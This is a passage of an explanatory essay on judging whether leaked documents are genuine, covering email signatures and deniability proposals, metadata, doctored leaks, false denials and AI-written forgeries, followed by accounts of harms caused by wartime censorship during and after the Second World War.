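Green thinks it was a mistake to make emails permanently verifiable, because users never asked for it and it rewards theft. Anyone who guesses a password also gets proof that the stolen messages are real. He wants Google to change its signing keys every few weeks and publish each old private key. Anyone could then forge an old Gmail message with a valid signature, so a signature would no longer be evidence that the message was real. Spam filters would still work, because they check mail within minutes or hours of sending. Stephen Farrell had already suggested the idea in *DKIM Key Sizes* (2016), a mailing-list exchange, so that Podesta could deny his emails again, "at least at the crypto level".

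Green also wrote that nobody had discussed this side effect when DKIM was designed. But one of the designers had already written in *Thinking About DKIM and Surveillance* (2019) that he and the others considered it a concern, though not a big enough one to stop the project.

KeyForge, which Green designed with Michael Specter and Sunoo Park, automates the publication of keys. A domain publishes one long-lived public key and keeps a secret master key, from which it generates a separate private key for each short period. The server publishes each period's private key once mail has had time to arrive, for which the designers allow 15 minutes. Later keys stay safe because nobody can compute them from earlier ones.

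This does not stop a thief who watches a mailbox live and publishes each message before the key is released. KeyForge therefore also lets users request signed messages addressed to themselves, with any content and any apparent sender. A thief with access to the mailbox could have requested such fakes, so his signed messages prove only that he has access, not that their contents are genuine.

The same paper outlines an alternative, TimeForge, in which no server has to publish a private key. Each email carries a proof that at least one of three statements is true, without revealing which:

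S(m) ∨ R(m) ∨ T(t + Δ)

The symbol ∨ means "or". S(m) means that whoever made the proof has the sender's signature on the message m, R(m) means that they have the recipient's signature on it, and T(t + Δ) means that they have a public timestamp from later than the sending time t plus a delay Δ. When the email arrives, no such timestamp exists yet, and the recipient knows he didn't sign the message, so it must have come from the sender. After the delay, anyone can get a timestamp and construct the same kind of proof for an invented message.

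A critic on the DKIM mailing list doubted that all this was necessary. He argued in *Thinking About DKIM and Surveillance* that servers can replace keys every hour once the process is automated. He also argued that most of the harm comes from stored collections of mail, and that publishing old keys would be enough to address it.

The main objection is that these schemes would also remove evidence of public wrongdoing. If the campaign had published its March signing key before October, Brazile could have called the email a forgery and nobody could have used the signature to refute her. Reporters would have had to rely on witnesses and details a forger could not have known. Green answers that most victims so far have been people much of the public was happy to see exposed, and that "bad things happen to good people too". Jackson concedes that the proposal sounds a bit like lying, but says it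 creates doubt about facts that ought to be private.

Green's argument is convincing for private citizens. It is weaker for officials, because theirs are the denials the public most needs to test. As a compromise, private providers could publish their old keys while government domains keep theirs secret, though this would miss officials who do government business from personal accounts. Another compromise is to rely on timestamps. If a provider only publishes old keys, an insider can still prove that an incriminating email is genuine by timestamping it before its key is published. Green regards this as a theoretical attack that can wait, but it would be a useful safeguard for a whistleblower. The full version of KeyForge would remove this safeguard, because the insider could have requested a forged email himself.

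It is also unclear how many thefts deniability would prevent. Newspapers published the Afghan war logs and the Xinjiang files without any signatures, so a thief can get interesting material published without them.

### What has changed since

Few providers seem to have adopted Green's proposal. In August 2023, Jackson released version 1.0 of dkim-rotate, a tool that automatically replaces keys and publishes the old private ones, but guessed that most users' providers were not doing this. Fastmail was replacing its keys without publishing the old private keys, so anyone who had archived the public keys could still verify old emails.

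The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets email standards, is working on a successor to DKIM. *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026) is still a working draft, dated 1 November 2026. *DKIM2 Explained*, a guide by the vendor PowerDMARC, reported in August that no mailbox provider had deployed it. Herr (2026), in *DKIM2 Best Practices*, expects a gradual transition and advises servers to sign with both versions until it is complete.

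As drafted, DKIM2 would make leaked email easier to verify. Its signatures cover nearly all header fields, the time of signing and the addresses the server sent the message to. A mailing list that alters a message must normally record the change, so that a checker can undo it and test the original signature. Receiving servers treat a signature as expired if it was more than 14 days old when the message arrived. Because the limit applies to the signature's age at delivery, somebody could still check a delivered message years later. The draft's security section does not mention publishing old private keys.

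### File metadata

Most leaked files are not emails and have no signature, but they do have *metadata*, the information that software and cameras store alongside the visible content. For example, in February 2003 the British government published a dossier on Iraq as a Word file, and the file's revision log contained the names of officials who had worked on it.

Anyone with free software can change the author's name or creation date stored in a file, or the camera model or location stored with a photograph. In June 2016 a hacker calling himself Guccifer 2.0 released Democratic Party documents in which the name of the last editor was recorded, in Cyrillic, as that of the founder of the Soviet secret police. A user can type any name into that field, so it could have been a Russian's joke or somebody else's attempt to implicate Russia.

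Metadata is much harder to fake consistently across thousands of files than in one. A camera's frame numbers should rise with time, no file should come from a software version released after the file's date, and drafts of one document should share the hidden identifiers that Word gives to editing sessions. The single camera serial number in the Tekes police photographs is evidence of this kind. But a forger who adds one fake to a genuine archive only has to match the files around it, so the consistency of the whole set is weak evidence that any one file is genuine.

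Some evidence about an email is stored where a forger can't change it. Each mail server that handles a message stamps it with a reference number and may keep the same number in its logs. A commenter on the blog post *How do you tell if leaked emails are genuine?*, who says he set up the White House's mail server, describes asking other administrators to search their logs for such numbers. He also caught forgers whose messages had Unix-style entries supposedly from a server that ran Microsoft software. Server logs are good evidence, but many administrators delete them after weeks or months.

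A scan or photograph of a document loses most of this evidence, because it is a new file whose metadata describe the scanner or phone. Only what is visible on the page survives, though that is occasionally enough to trace a printout. In 2017 The Intercept published a scan of a secret report by the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service. The scan preserved faint yellow dots that many colour printers add to each page, and Graham decoded them into a printer's serial number and a time on 9 May 2017. That was when the report was printed, not when it was written. Because such traces can help identify a source, a careful source may strip metadata or send only a retyped copy, so missing metadata is not in itself suspicious.

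## How can a genuine leak mislead, and why do false denials work?

A reader can know where a leaked archive came from and still be misled by it. Somebody may have altered one page or withheld the other side's papers, and a journalist can misread an unaltered document. People embarrassed by genuine leaks also call them fake, and experiments suggest that this often helps them.

### Altered files

Stealing thousands of real documents and adding false material is easier than forging them all. In *Organizational Doxing and Disinformation* (2016), the security specialist Bruce Schneier warned that hackers would soon do this. He asked readers to imagine telling the press that a stolen archive was accurate except for one memo, and thought nobody would believe the denial.

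On 7 October 2016 David Satter, an American journalist banned from Russia, typed his password into a fake Google page. On 22 October CyberBerkut, a self-described group of pro-Russian hacktivists, published some of his stolen documents. Hulcoop, Scott-Railton and colleagues (2017) compared them with the originals in *Tainted Leaks*, a report from the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto. Several were unchanged, but somebody had rewritten a report Satter had sent to the National Endowment for Democracy, an American grant-maker.

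The original described a project at Radio Liberty, a broadcaster funded by the American government, and listed 14 articles, while CyberBerkut's version listed 24. Almost all the additions were real articles from other outlets, mostly about corruption around President Putin, and the forger repeatedly added work by the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. The forger also removed mentions of Radio Liberty and changed the dates to fit the longer list. The altered document appeared to describe a secret American programme to pay for attacks on Putin. RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, cited it as evidence of "over 20" such reports, though only the doctored version listed that many.

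Many of the usual tests of authenticity would have missed these changes. A reporter who looked up the added articles would have found nearly all of them. One addition seemed to show inside knowledge, because it announced an article due in the newspaper *Vedomosti* two or three days after the leak. The researchers found no evidence that the article appeared, so the forger may have invented it. CyberBerkut had also posted screenshots, which carry no signature or useful metadata. The original exposed the changes, but Satter had to give it to strangers after thieves had already published his mail.

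CyberBerkut had released altered files from the Open Society Foundations, another grant-maker, in 2015. Someone had added a row to a budget so that the foundations appeared to fund Navalny's organisation, and had typed a dollar amount in the approval-date column. The changes came to light because another site, DC Leaks, later published unaltered copies of the same files. Hulcoop and colleagues then confirmed the changes against originals from the foundations, which also help to fund the Citizen Lab. That funding matters little here because anyone can repeat the comparison using the two public releases. The researchers found overlaps with known Russian hacking operations but no conclusive link to a particular government agency.

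Someone made a similar alteration to a slide from the Discord leak of 2023, in which an American airman posted photographs of secret Pentagon briefings to a chat group. The original slide estimated that the war in Ukraine had killed 35,500 to 43,000 Russian soldiers and 16,000 to 17,500 Ukrainians. A version that spread on Telegram that April gave 16,000 to 17,500 Russian dead and 61,000 to 71,500 Ukrainian. The forger had apparently used the Ukrainian estimate for Russia, then swapped the first two digits of each number to make a new estimate for Ukraine. Earlier photographs of the slide were still online, so researchers quickly found the change.

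In all of these cases, somebody still had an unaltered copy. If the victim has deleted the file or is too frightened to produce it, the alteration may never be discovered. A Munk School press release on the Citizen Lab's findings describes the method as planting "fakes in a forest of facts". It works because readers who have found several pages to be genuine tend to trust the rest.

### One side's papers

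A leaker can also mislead people by choosing which unaltered documents to release. In 2016 the public read tens of thousands of emails from the Democratic National Committee and Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, but nothing similar from the Republicans. American intelligence agencies concluded in January 2017 that Russia had also collected material on some Republican-affiliated targets but had not run a comparable disclosure campaign.

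The Democratic emails were mostly ordinary office mail, with staff complaining about rivals and planning how to handle donors. Readers could learn from them what Democrats did, but not whether Republicans did the same. Many people compared the parties anyway, because they had detailed evidence of one party's private conduct and only the other's public statements.

No test of authenticity can detect this, since every document may be genuine. A reporter can ask what the other side's files would probably contain and who chose to leave them out, and should tell readers that the comparison is missing. The emails still show that Donna Brazile passed a debate question to the Clinton campaign, and nothing in Republican emails would change that. Selection does the most damage to comparisons and claims about what is typical, and much less to a specific claim that one document can prove.

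### A misread transcript

Masao Yoshida managed the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant when a tsunami wrecked it in March 2011. A government inquiry later questioned him for about 28 hours and kept the transcript secret, as he had wished. He died in 2013. The *Asahi Shimbun*, one of Japan's largest newspapers, obtained a copy. On 20 May 2014 it reported that about 650 workers, some 90 per cent of those on site, had disobeyed his orders on 15 March 2011 and fled to another plant about ten kilometres away.

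The transcript was genuine, and most of the workers had gone to the second plant. But Yoshida had told the inquiry that he meant them to wait somewhere nearby with low radiation, and that his instruction had probably changed as people passed it on. The workers could hardly have disobeyed an order they never received. Yoshida also said that, on reflection, the second plant was the right place to go. The newspaper's front-page story left out that remark, and foreign newspapers repeated the claim that the workers had fled.

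The document's secrecy made the mistake easier to make and slower to correct. To protect its source, the *Asahi* let very few of its staff read the transcript. Other newspapers could not check the story until they obtained copies in August, and their reading contradicted it. On 11 September, 114 days after the article, the *Asahi*'s president retracted it and apologised, and the government published the transcript the same day. Some Japanese lawyers and journalists thought a full retraction went too far, because Yoshida's intended order and the workers' movements really had differed. Their point supports a correction, but not the original headline, which accused hundreds of people of disobedience. A newspaper with an exclusive document can reduce this risk by publishing the relevant pages in full and interviewing the people the document describes. The *Asahi* had failed to interview the workers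 who left.

### The liar's dividend

The *liar's dividend* is the benefit a person gains by calling genuine evidence fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term when writing about deepfakes, realistic videos made or altered by AI. They argued that once people know evidence can be faked, a guilty person can more plausibly claim that real evidence is fake.

To measure the benefit of false denials, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran five survey experiments on 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant saw a true story about an embarrassing remark by one of four politicians, two from each party and none still in office. Most participants read the story, but in two experiments about half watched a video of the remark. In four experiments, some participants then saw a reply that the researchers had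 written for the politician, calling the story fake, while others saw no reply. One version of the reply stressed that it is hard to know what is true these days, and the other blamed the politician's opponents. Participants then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

The table shows the change in support, in standard deviations, compared with no reply for the two experiments that used both text and video. A gain of 0.2 would move a typical participant from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

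| Reply | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is hard to know what is true | 0.19 | 0.24 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| My opponents are behind this | 0.15 | 0.21 | No clear effect | 0.14 |

Among participants who read the story in 2021, about 44 per cent of those who saw no reply said they would not support the politician. Falsely calling the story misinformation cut that share to between 32 and 34 per cent. Even supporters of the opposing party became slightly more supportive of the politician, though from a very low starting point.

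It is less clear why the lie works. Three of the experiments found that it had no significant effect on belief in the story. The last experiment asked more precisely whether the politician "really said" the words, and belief fell from 44 per cent to about 36 per cent. The question in the other three may have been too vague to detect a change in belief, or some participants may have given the politician credit for fighting back even though they thought the story was true.

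A further experiment, with 2,996 participants, compared the claim of misinformation with an apology and with a plain denial. The claim of misinformation produced 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology, but only 0.06 more than the plain denial, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiments therefore show that denying a true story increases support, but not that calling it fake news adds much to a plain denial.

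Most leaked documents are text, the format in which false denials worked best. Readers of a memo or email have no face or voice to recognise, and most cannot check its signature or history. If the results apply to leaks, an official has more to gain from denying a leaked memo than from denying a recording. They may not apply fully, because the researchers removed most signs of which outlet had reported the story, whereas a newspaper publishing a leak can explain how it checked the documents. In another experiment, Schiff and colleagues found that a fact-check can eliminate the politician's gain from a false denial, so newspapers have good reason to publish their checks along with the story.

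The advantage of video may also have shrunk. In 2022 the same team repeated its 2021 experiment exactly and already found one false denial that worked against video. The researchers suggest that participants had become more aware of deepfakes, or that the recent elections had made them more partisan. The replies were also not quite equivalent, since the video version claimed that somebody had made a deepfake while the text version only denied the story. Video generators have improved greatly since then, so those results are a poor guide to how viewers would react now.

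### What is a denial worth?

An innocent official will deny a forgery, but a guilty one may deny a genuine document, so the value of a denial as evidence depends on how often each happens. Suppose, for illustration, that a ministry would deny 95 per cent of forgeries and 60 per cent of genuine leaks. A denial would then multiply the odds that a document is genuine by 0.6 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.63, which would reduce an even chance to 39 per cent. If the ministry denied every leaked document, whether forged or genuine, a denial would leave the odds unchanged.

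South Sudan's justice ministry came close to announcing such a policy in 2026, after a purported leak of an investigation report on Benjamin Bol Mel, a former vice president, appeared online. According to Eye Radio's *Justice ministry dismisses alleged “Bol Mel leak report” as fabricated*, the investigating committee replied that any document surfacing through anonymous digital channels is "by definition, a forgery". That definition would also make the Xinjiang Police Files forgeries, since an anonymous hacker supplied them. It treats unauthorised documents as inauthentic, so the committee could reject a file without examining it.

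The denial may well be right even though its main argument is bad, and the rest of the statement deserves more attention. The committee said that it had no record of the "electronic diary" or the financial claims in the document, that it does not issue "leak reports", and that the document lacked a letterhead and serial number. A working draft might have neither, and whoever posted the document could have added the title. But a real final report would probably have had both, so their absence is some evidence of forgery if the committee has described its procedures correctly. Nobody outside the committee can confirm those procedures without a genuine report to compare.

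Reports claimed that hackers had stolen files from India's defence research agency. In July 2026 the defence ministry responded. According to the Free Press Journal's *'Outdated & Unclassified'*, officials said the files were old and mostly unclassified, that some came from a breach between 2020 and 2022, and that criminals had fabricated and manipulated them to look recent and sensitive. These claims are compatible because files can be both old and altered, as the Satter case shows, and a seller of stale data has an obvious reason to change the dates.

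This reply is more useful than South Sudan's because it admits an earlier breach. The ministry had no reason to invent one, so the admission is good evidence that some of the material is genuine. Its claim of tampering is weaker because, in the reported statement, officials did not identify an altered page. Anyone who kept a copy from the earlier breach could test that claim by comparing the copy with the disputed material.

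Some denials dispute only the wording. In December 2025 *Der Spiegel* published extracts from a call among European leaders. The Independent's *Macron risks row with Trump after saying US will ‘betray Ukraine’* reported that President Emmanuel Macron of France had supposedly warned on the call that the United States might "betray" Ukraine over territory. Mediafax's *Dezvăluiri* says that Macron's office replied that he "did not use these words", while the German chancellor's office declined to confirm the remarks attributed to him. Neither office denied that the call had taken place, which supports the claim that the leak came from a real conversation. But Macron may have used a milder phrase, and only a recording or another participant could show which version was right.

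### Forgeries written by AI

In 2016, a reader questioned Schneier's point that thousands of documents are hard to forge, commenting beneath the essay that software could write articles and might one day fill a fake archive. A language model can now produce thousands of memos with consistent names, dates and office jargon, and image generators can add letterheads, stamps and creases. AppZen sells software for checking expense claims, so it profits from worry about fraud but also sees a great many receipts. It said that AI-made receipts accounted for about 14 per cent of the fraudulent documents it caught in September 2025, up from none a year earlier.

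People without practice are poor at spotting machine-written text. Clark and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, found that untrained readers did no better than chance at identifying text from GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, and that brief training raised their accuracy only to about 55 per cent. Experience helps far more than brief training. In a 2025 experiment by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, five people who often used AI for writing judged 300 English articles, and their majority verdict was wrong about only one.

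Early software for detecting AI-written text was unreliable. OpenAI's detector, released in January 2023, caught 26 per cent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human text, and the company withdrew it within six months. Liang and colleagues (2023) found that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, about 61 per cent of a set of English essays by non-native speakers. Some later commercial detectors make far fewer mistakes on long passages of ordinary prose. But leaked files are often short, translated or full of standard phrases, so good results on essays and news articles may not apply to them.

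Even a perfect AI-text detector could not establish that a memo was forged, because plenty of officials now draft real memos with chatbots. If 40 per cent of a ministry's genuine memos and 80 per cent of forged ones were machine-written, correctly finding that a memo was machine-written would only double the odds of forgery. A forger who changes two numbers on a real slide, as in the Discord leak, leaves almost nothing for a text detector to find. Reporters therefore still need an original for comparison, a valid signature, or a fact that outsiders could not have known.

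### The Macron–Burnham transcript

At the end of November 2026, an account called Well-wisher81 on the blogging site Medium posted a supposed transcript of a telephone call between Macron and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham. In it, the two agree to keep Ukraine fighting until at least 2029 and to deprive Russia of Crimea and Kaliningrad, its exclave on the Baltic. The text was in Japanese with an English translation. Lead Stories' *What We Know About Claims That A Transcript Of A Telephone Call* (2026) notes that the post named no source and did not explain why it was in Japanese, and that the account had published nothing else.

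The text spread suspiciously fast. HotNews.ro's *„Cine a inventat falsa discuție Macron-Burnham”* reports that two Russian war bloggers posted about it minutes apart at around 21:00 Moscow time on 2 December. State news agencies quoted one of them almost at once, and by 21:27 the foreign ministry's spokeswoman had condemned the two leaders for chauvinism. Somebody may have coordinated this, or Russian officials may have seized on a text that suited them.

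The language is better evidence. Infokava's *Russia summons UK and French envoys over fake "Macron-Burnham call" transcript*, which summarises checks by other outlets, says the Japanese version writes "MI-6" with a hyphen, as Russians do but English and Japanese writers do not. Both versions also have grammatical mistakes. A bad translator could have added those to a real transcript, but a Russian spelling is hard to explain in a Japanese record of a conversation between a Frenchman and an Englishman.

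The diary evidence against the call is weak. Fakti.bg's *Japanese transcript of unverified conversation between Macron and Burnham alarms Moscow* found that Macron's official schedule had him at a European summit in Brussels on 16 October, the date of the alleged call, but he could have telephoned from there. Downing Street told Lead Stories that the leaders had not spoken that day and that it publishes accounts of all the prime minister's conversations with other leaders. However, a government plotting in secret would not publish an account of the conversation.

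The two governments' denial carries more weight. In a joint statement quoted in CBS News' *France, U.K. call Russia's claim of annexation discussion a "crude attempt at disinformation"* (2026), they said the call did not happen. If false, that denial would be riskier than disputing a phrase, because call records or an aide could expose it. When a call leaked a year earlier, Macron's office objected only to the wording. That is only one case, but it suggests that Paris does not automatically deny that a leaked call took place.

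Russia's insistence that the transcript is real adds almost no evidence that it is. TASS's *Macron's office says transcript of conversation with Burnham fake* reports that Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, vouched for the substance of the call because he knew the attitudes of European elites. A forger would also try to write what Russians expect European leaders to say. Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, denied that the transcript was a fake but wrote that even if it were, it would be a fine reminder of what such leaders were like.

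The transcript is very probably a forgery, though Aktuálně.cz's *„Zahnat je do stepi.“* reported that Reuters could not verify its authenticity or origin. It is much less certain who wrote it. According to Meduza's *How Russian propaganda is using a fake Macron–Burnham conversation to frighten Russians* (2026), sources close to the Kremlin's domestic policy team attributed the idea to strategists at the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm whose own files had leaked. The agency has a record of such work, and a source told Meduza that the aim was to keep Europeans out of the peace talks. Peskov did use the transcript to argue for excluding them. But the sources are anonymous, and other outlets have not published independent evidence that the firm was responsible. Medium removed the post and told Reuters that it was investigating the account, whose login records might show who had created it.

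## What has wartime censorship kept from people in danger?

Governments at war censor news to keep it from the enemy, but this also keeps it from their own citizens, who read the same newspapers and hear the same broadcasts. During the Second World War and just after it, Allied officials withheld news of tornadoes, unexploded bombs, poison gas and radiation sickness from people who could have used it to protect themselves or treat the injured.

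### Who decided, and what they could ban

Under *voluntary censorship*, American newspapers and radio stations agreed to withhold listed kinds of news at the government's request. In a radio speech on 9 December 1941, President Franklin Roosevelt said that war news could be published only if officials had confirmed it and it did not help the enemy "directly or indirectly". *Time* pointed out that the second condition, read literally, could rule out news of strikes and even criticism of the government.

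A week later Roosevelt put Byron Price, the executive news editor of the Associated Press, in charge of a new Office of Censorship. The office issued codes for the press and radio in January 1942. *Wartime Press Censorship by the U.S. Armed Forces* (Aswell, 1990) reprints versions of them. The codes covered troop and ship movements, air-raid damage, war production, fortifications and the weather, among other subjects. An editor could print a listed item once the "appropriate authority", usually the Army, the Navy or a civilian agency, released it, and could telephone Price's office if in doubt. Price published his rules and his reasons. One exception was a confidential request in June 1943 that editors and broadcasters not mention experiments with atomic energy or uranium. The office closed on 15 August 1945, hours after Japan surrendered.

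The system was only partly voluntary. Censors checked mail and cables leaving the country, correspondents with the armed forces had to submit their copy, and the Espionage Act still applied at home. In 1942 a *Chicago Tribune* reporter was nearly indicted under it for an accurate account of the Battle of Midway. But Price's office could also refuse to back the military. To protect morale, the War Department wanted to suppress the news that General George Patton had slapped two sick soldiers, but the office told the broadcaster Drew Pearson that he could use the story.

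British editors could submit articles to a censor for protection against prosecution. They could still print what he stopped, but they risked prosecution if they did. The ministries that ran the armed services had a stronger power because they could withhold information for as long as they chose. According to The Conversation, the submarine HMS *Triumph* hit a mine on 26 December 1939 and sailed 300 miles home with part of her bow missing, but no newspaper reported it for 21 months. Even the chief press censor, Rear Admiral George Thompson, complained about this delay in his memoirs.

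In occupied Japan, General Douglas MacArthur's headquarters issued a press code in September 1945 and made the main newspapers submit articles before printing them. The code was mostly broad bans, such as one on anything that might disturb "public tranquility". It did not mention the atomic bomb, so editors had to guess what a censor would allow. Censors also forbade newspapers to leave blank spaces or otherwise reveal any cuts, whereas Americans in 1942 could look up what their newspapers were leaving out. By 1948, MacArthur's staff were checking most newspapers only after publication, and they ended the censorship in 1949.

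### The censors' best case

Censorship is most valuable when the enemy has no other way to learn whether a weapon works. Japanese suicide pilots who hit American ships did not return to report it, so the US Navy banned news of the damage, which left Japanese commanders unsure how well the attacks worked. The Navy also hid how well its submarines were surviving Japanese depth charges. In June 1943 Andrew May, a congressman back from a tour of the Pacific, told reporters that the Japanese were setting the charges to explode at too shallow a depth. Charles Lockwood, who commanded the Pacific submarines, later blamed the remark for the loss of ten submarines and 800 men. His figure is a guess, because nobody knows how far Japan changed its tactics in response, but the remark did put submarine crews at risk.

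Keeping these secrets put the public in little additional danger. The sailors under attack already knew about the suicide pilots, and civilians at home could not have protected anyone by reading about depth charges. Censorship is harder to defend when information that would help the enemy would also help someone in danger.

### Weather news

Storms generally cross North America from west to east. The Office of Censorship argued that enemy ships could therefore use reports from inland cities to predict the weather off the coast a day or two later. Under its code, a newspaper could print official forecasts only for places within about 150 miles. Radio stations, which submarines could hear offshore, could not mention the weather unless officials authorised it.

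On the afternoon of 16 March 1942, a tornado touched down near Berclair, Mississippi, and cut a path more than 110 miles long. Popular Science's *During WWII, the U.S. government censored the weather* recounts that eight more had struck within 100 miles of Memphis by 6:57 that evening. The Memphis station WREC then broadcast an appeal for doctors and nurses to go to communities south and west of the city, but under censorship rules it could not say why. Tornadoes continued until just after 9:30 p.m. The Office of Censorship cleared the news at 10:55, about seven hours after the first tornado touched down. The outbreak killed about 150 people across several states.

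Wartime censors kept radio stations from telling towns further along a tornado's path that it was already on the ground. Nobody can say how many of the victims an earlier broadcast would have saved. The censors had no official tornado warnings to suppress, because the Weather Bureau did not issue them at the time, even in peacetime. A U-boat captain might have learned from a broadcast that a storm was a day or two away, but that was surely worth less than a few minutes' notice to a town in the storm's path. The revised radio code of June 1942 exempted emergency warnings, but only if the Weather Bureau had released them.

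A hurricane killed 19 people around Galveston Bay, Texas, on 27 July 1943. Popular Science blames the government's restrictions on weather information, but press censorship was probably not the main cause, because the storm surprised the forecasters too and they had issued no warning for newspapers to print. Merchant ships in the Gulf of Mexico would normally have reported the storm, but they were keeping radio silence to protect their crews from submarines, and this put people on shore at greater risk.

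The restrictions also damaged trust in official warnings. When a hurricane approached Miami in 1942, the government gave less than 24 hours' notice, long after rumours began to spread. The *Miami News* wrote that much of the public doubted the Weather Bureau even when it finally told the truth.

Price deserves credit for reviewing his own restrictions and lifting most of them on 12 October 1943, after about 21 months and nearly two years before the war ended. He explained that their benefits were shrinking and no longer justified the harm to farming, aviation and shipping.

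### The balloon bombs

From November 1944 to April 1945, Japan launched some 9,000 hydrogen balloons into the high-altitude winds that blow across the Pacific. According to Bunk, each carried two incendiaries and a 33-pound anti-personnel bomb. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Balloon Bombs* estimates that perhaps a thousand reached North America, although people reported only about 285. That would leave several hundred unaccounted for, many of them in remote forests and some with live bombs that a hiker or logger could come across.

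After two news reports on Japanese balloon bombs in early January 1945, the Office of Censorship asked the press to publish nothing more about them. *Japanese Balloon Bombs Over U.S. West Coast* says officials wanted to keep Japan from learning whether the balloons were arriving and to avoid panic. Officials did alert veterinarians, agricultural officers and rural youth clubs, asking them to watch for strange illnesses in crops and livestock because the balloons might have carried diseases. But they did not warn the general public to leave the balloons alone.

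On 5 May 1945 a minister, Archie Mitchell, and his pregnant wife, Elsie, took five children on a church outing to Gearhart Mountain, near Bly in southern Oregon. While he was with the car, the others found a balloon on the ground. Its bomb exploded and killed all six. The authorities at first let newspapers report only an explosion of unknown cause. The War and Navy Departments did not publicly describe the balloons and tell people not to touch them until 22 May, 17 days after the deaths and more than four months after the blackout began. They reasoned that saving even one life would outweigh anything Japan gained by learning that some balloons had arrived.

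Lives mattered just as much in January, but information about the balloons was more useful to Japan then because it was still launching them. The blackout seems to have kept Japan largely ignorant. *Japanese Balloon Bombs* says that the Japanese authorities learned only after the war that any balloons had reached North America. This may be slightly too strong, since they could have seen the two January reports, but they knew very little about where the balloons landed or what damage they did.

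Writers disagree about whether this ignorance helped the United States, and Aswell sets out both views. Some argue that the blackout stopped Japan from enlarging the campaign, others that Japan would have cancelled it sooner had it known that only 285 of 9,300 balloons, about 3 per cent, had turned up. The blackout discouraged the Japanese and probably helped to end the campaign, but they might have stopped in April anyway because the winds were weakening and hydrogen was running short.

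Even if the blackout was decisive, it was broader than it needed to be. To improve the attacks, Japan needed to know where and when balloons had landed and what they had damaged. A warning not to touch strange objects in the woods could have left all of that out. Mentioning balloons would have confirmed that some had arrived, but officials could have warned about unexploded bombs in general, including those from American training ranges. They could also have privately warned churches and schools in the western forests, as they had warned the veterinarians.

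### Mustard gas at Bari

On the night of 2 December 1943, German bombers attacked the crowded harbour of Bari, in southern Italy. One of the ships they destroyed was the *John Harvey*, an American freighter with a secret cargo of about 2,000 mustard-gas bombs. The Allies had sent the bombs so that they could retaliate if Germany used gas first.

Mustard agent is an oily liquid that burns the skin, eyes and lungs, but symptoms usually take hours to appear. At Bari it mixed with fuel oil on the water, where hundreds of sailors were swimming. Those on board who knew about the cargo died when the ship exploded, and nobody told the hospitals. Doctors and nurses needed to strip and wash the survivors at once. Instead, they treated many of them for shock and cold, wrapping them in blankets over their oily clothes, which kept the poison against their skin.

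Stewart Alexander, an American army doctor trained in chemical warfare, arrived five days after the raid. He identified mustard gas from the patients' burns and their positions in the harbour, and a diver then recovered part of an American gas bomb. Hospitals counted more than 600 military casualties from the gas, of whom 83 had died by the end of the month. Some of the 83 would have died even if the doctors had known about the gas from the start. Nobody counted the civilian victims reliably.

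The official communiqué of 4 December reported only damage and "a number of casualties" from the raid. The *Washington Post* revealed the scale of the disaster almost a fortnight later, and *Time* called the government's reluctance to tell the facts worse than the bad news. The gas stayed secret even then, and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, insisted that British records attribute the injuries to burns from enemy action. The United States declassified its records in 1959, and the British government acknowledged the gas to surviving servicemen only in the 1980s, when it revised their pensions.

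Allied leaders feared that Germany would take the cargo as proof that the Allies were about to start a gas war, and would respond by using gas first. This was a serious reason for keeping the story out of the newspapers, especially in the months before the Normandy landings. The Allies may not have kept the secret, since by some accounts German radio was soon taunting their troops about their own gas. The fear did not justify leaving the hospitals uninformed, because someone who knew the ship's cargo could have warned the doctors privately that night without lifting the press ban. Secrecy after the war was also hard to justify, because it denied survivors an explanation for lasting damage to their eyes and lungs long after any risk of a gas war with Germany had passed.

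### Radiation sickness

In the weeks after American aircraft dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, people who had seemed unhurt began to bleed, lose their hair and die. The Australian reporter Wilfred Burchett reached Hiroshima and described an "atomic plague" in London's *Daily Express* on 5 September. George Weller of the *Chicago Daily News* entered Nagasaki the next day, defying MacArthur's travel ban, and wrote about hospital patients dying of what he called "Disease X".

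Burchett had got his report out without submitting it to MacArthur's censors. Weller submitted his to the censors in Tokyo, and they released none of it. He also lost track of his carbon copies. His son found them in 2003, after Weller's death, and the *Mainichi Shimbun*, a Japanese newspaper, published some of them in 2005, nearly sixty years after he wrote them.

Burchett had already reported the illness, so the loss of Weller's dispatches did not by itself keep it secret. The confiscation of medical evidence probably did more harm. A historian writing in The Conversation found that American officials took Japanese doctors' reports, case notes, biopsy slides, photographs and films and sent them to the United States, where some stayed classified for decades. The American government also classified the reports of its own four investigating teams. Doctors in the two cities were treating an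 illness that nobody had seen on such a scale, and they could not freely publish what they learned. In the newspapers their patients read, the occupation authorities restricted criticism of the bombings and denied that radiation had any after-effects.

The historian gives several reasons for the secrecy. Before the bombings, the bomb's scientists had only calculations of its radiation's effects. Officials wanted to reassure Allied troops who were about to land in Japan. They also wanted people to see the bomb as an ordinary but more powerful weapon, and not to associate it with chemical warfare.

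These reasons are all weaker than those for hiding the balloon landings. Japan had surrendered, so its forces could no longer exploit the news. The United States could reasonably hide the bomb's design from the Soviet Union, and perhaps detailed radiation measurements too, but describing symptoms and treatments would not have helped anyone build a bomb. If officials were unsure about the danger to their troops, they had a reason to study it openly and no grounds for denying it. Protecting the bomb's reputation was a political aim, the kind *Time* had warned about in 1941.

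The censorship was never complete. John Hersey's *Hiroshima* described radiation sickness in detail and became an American bestseller in 1946. A Japanese edition did not appear until 1949, and the magazine *Asahi Graph* did not print a large set of photographs of the victims until August 1952, after the occupation had ended. An American in 1946 could read more about radiation sickness than many of the people who had it. The historian cautions that the effects of the censorship are hard to measure, partly because information leaked out in many ways.

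### The wars of 2025 and 2026

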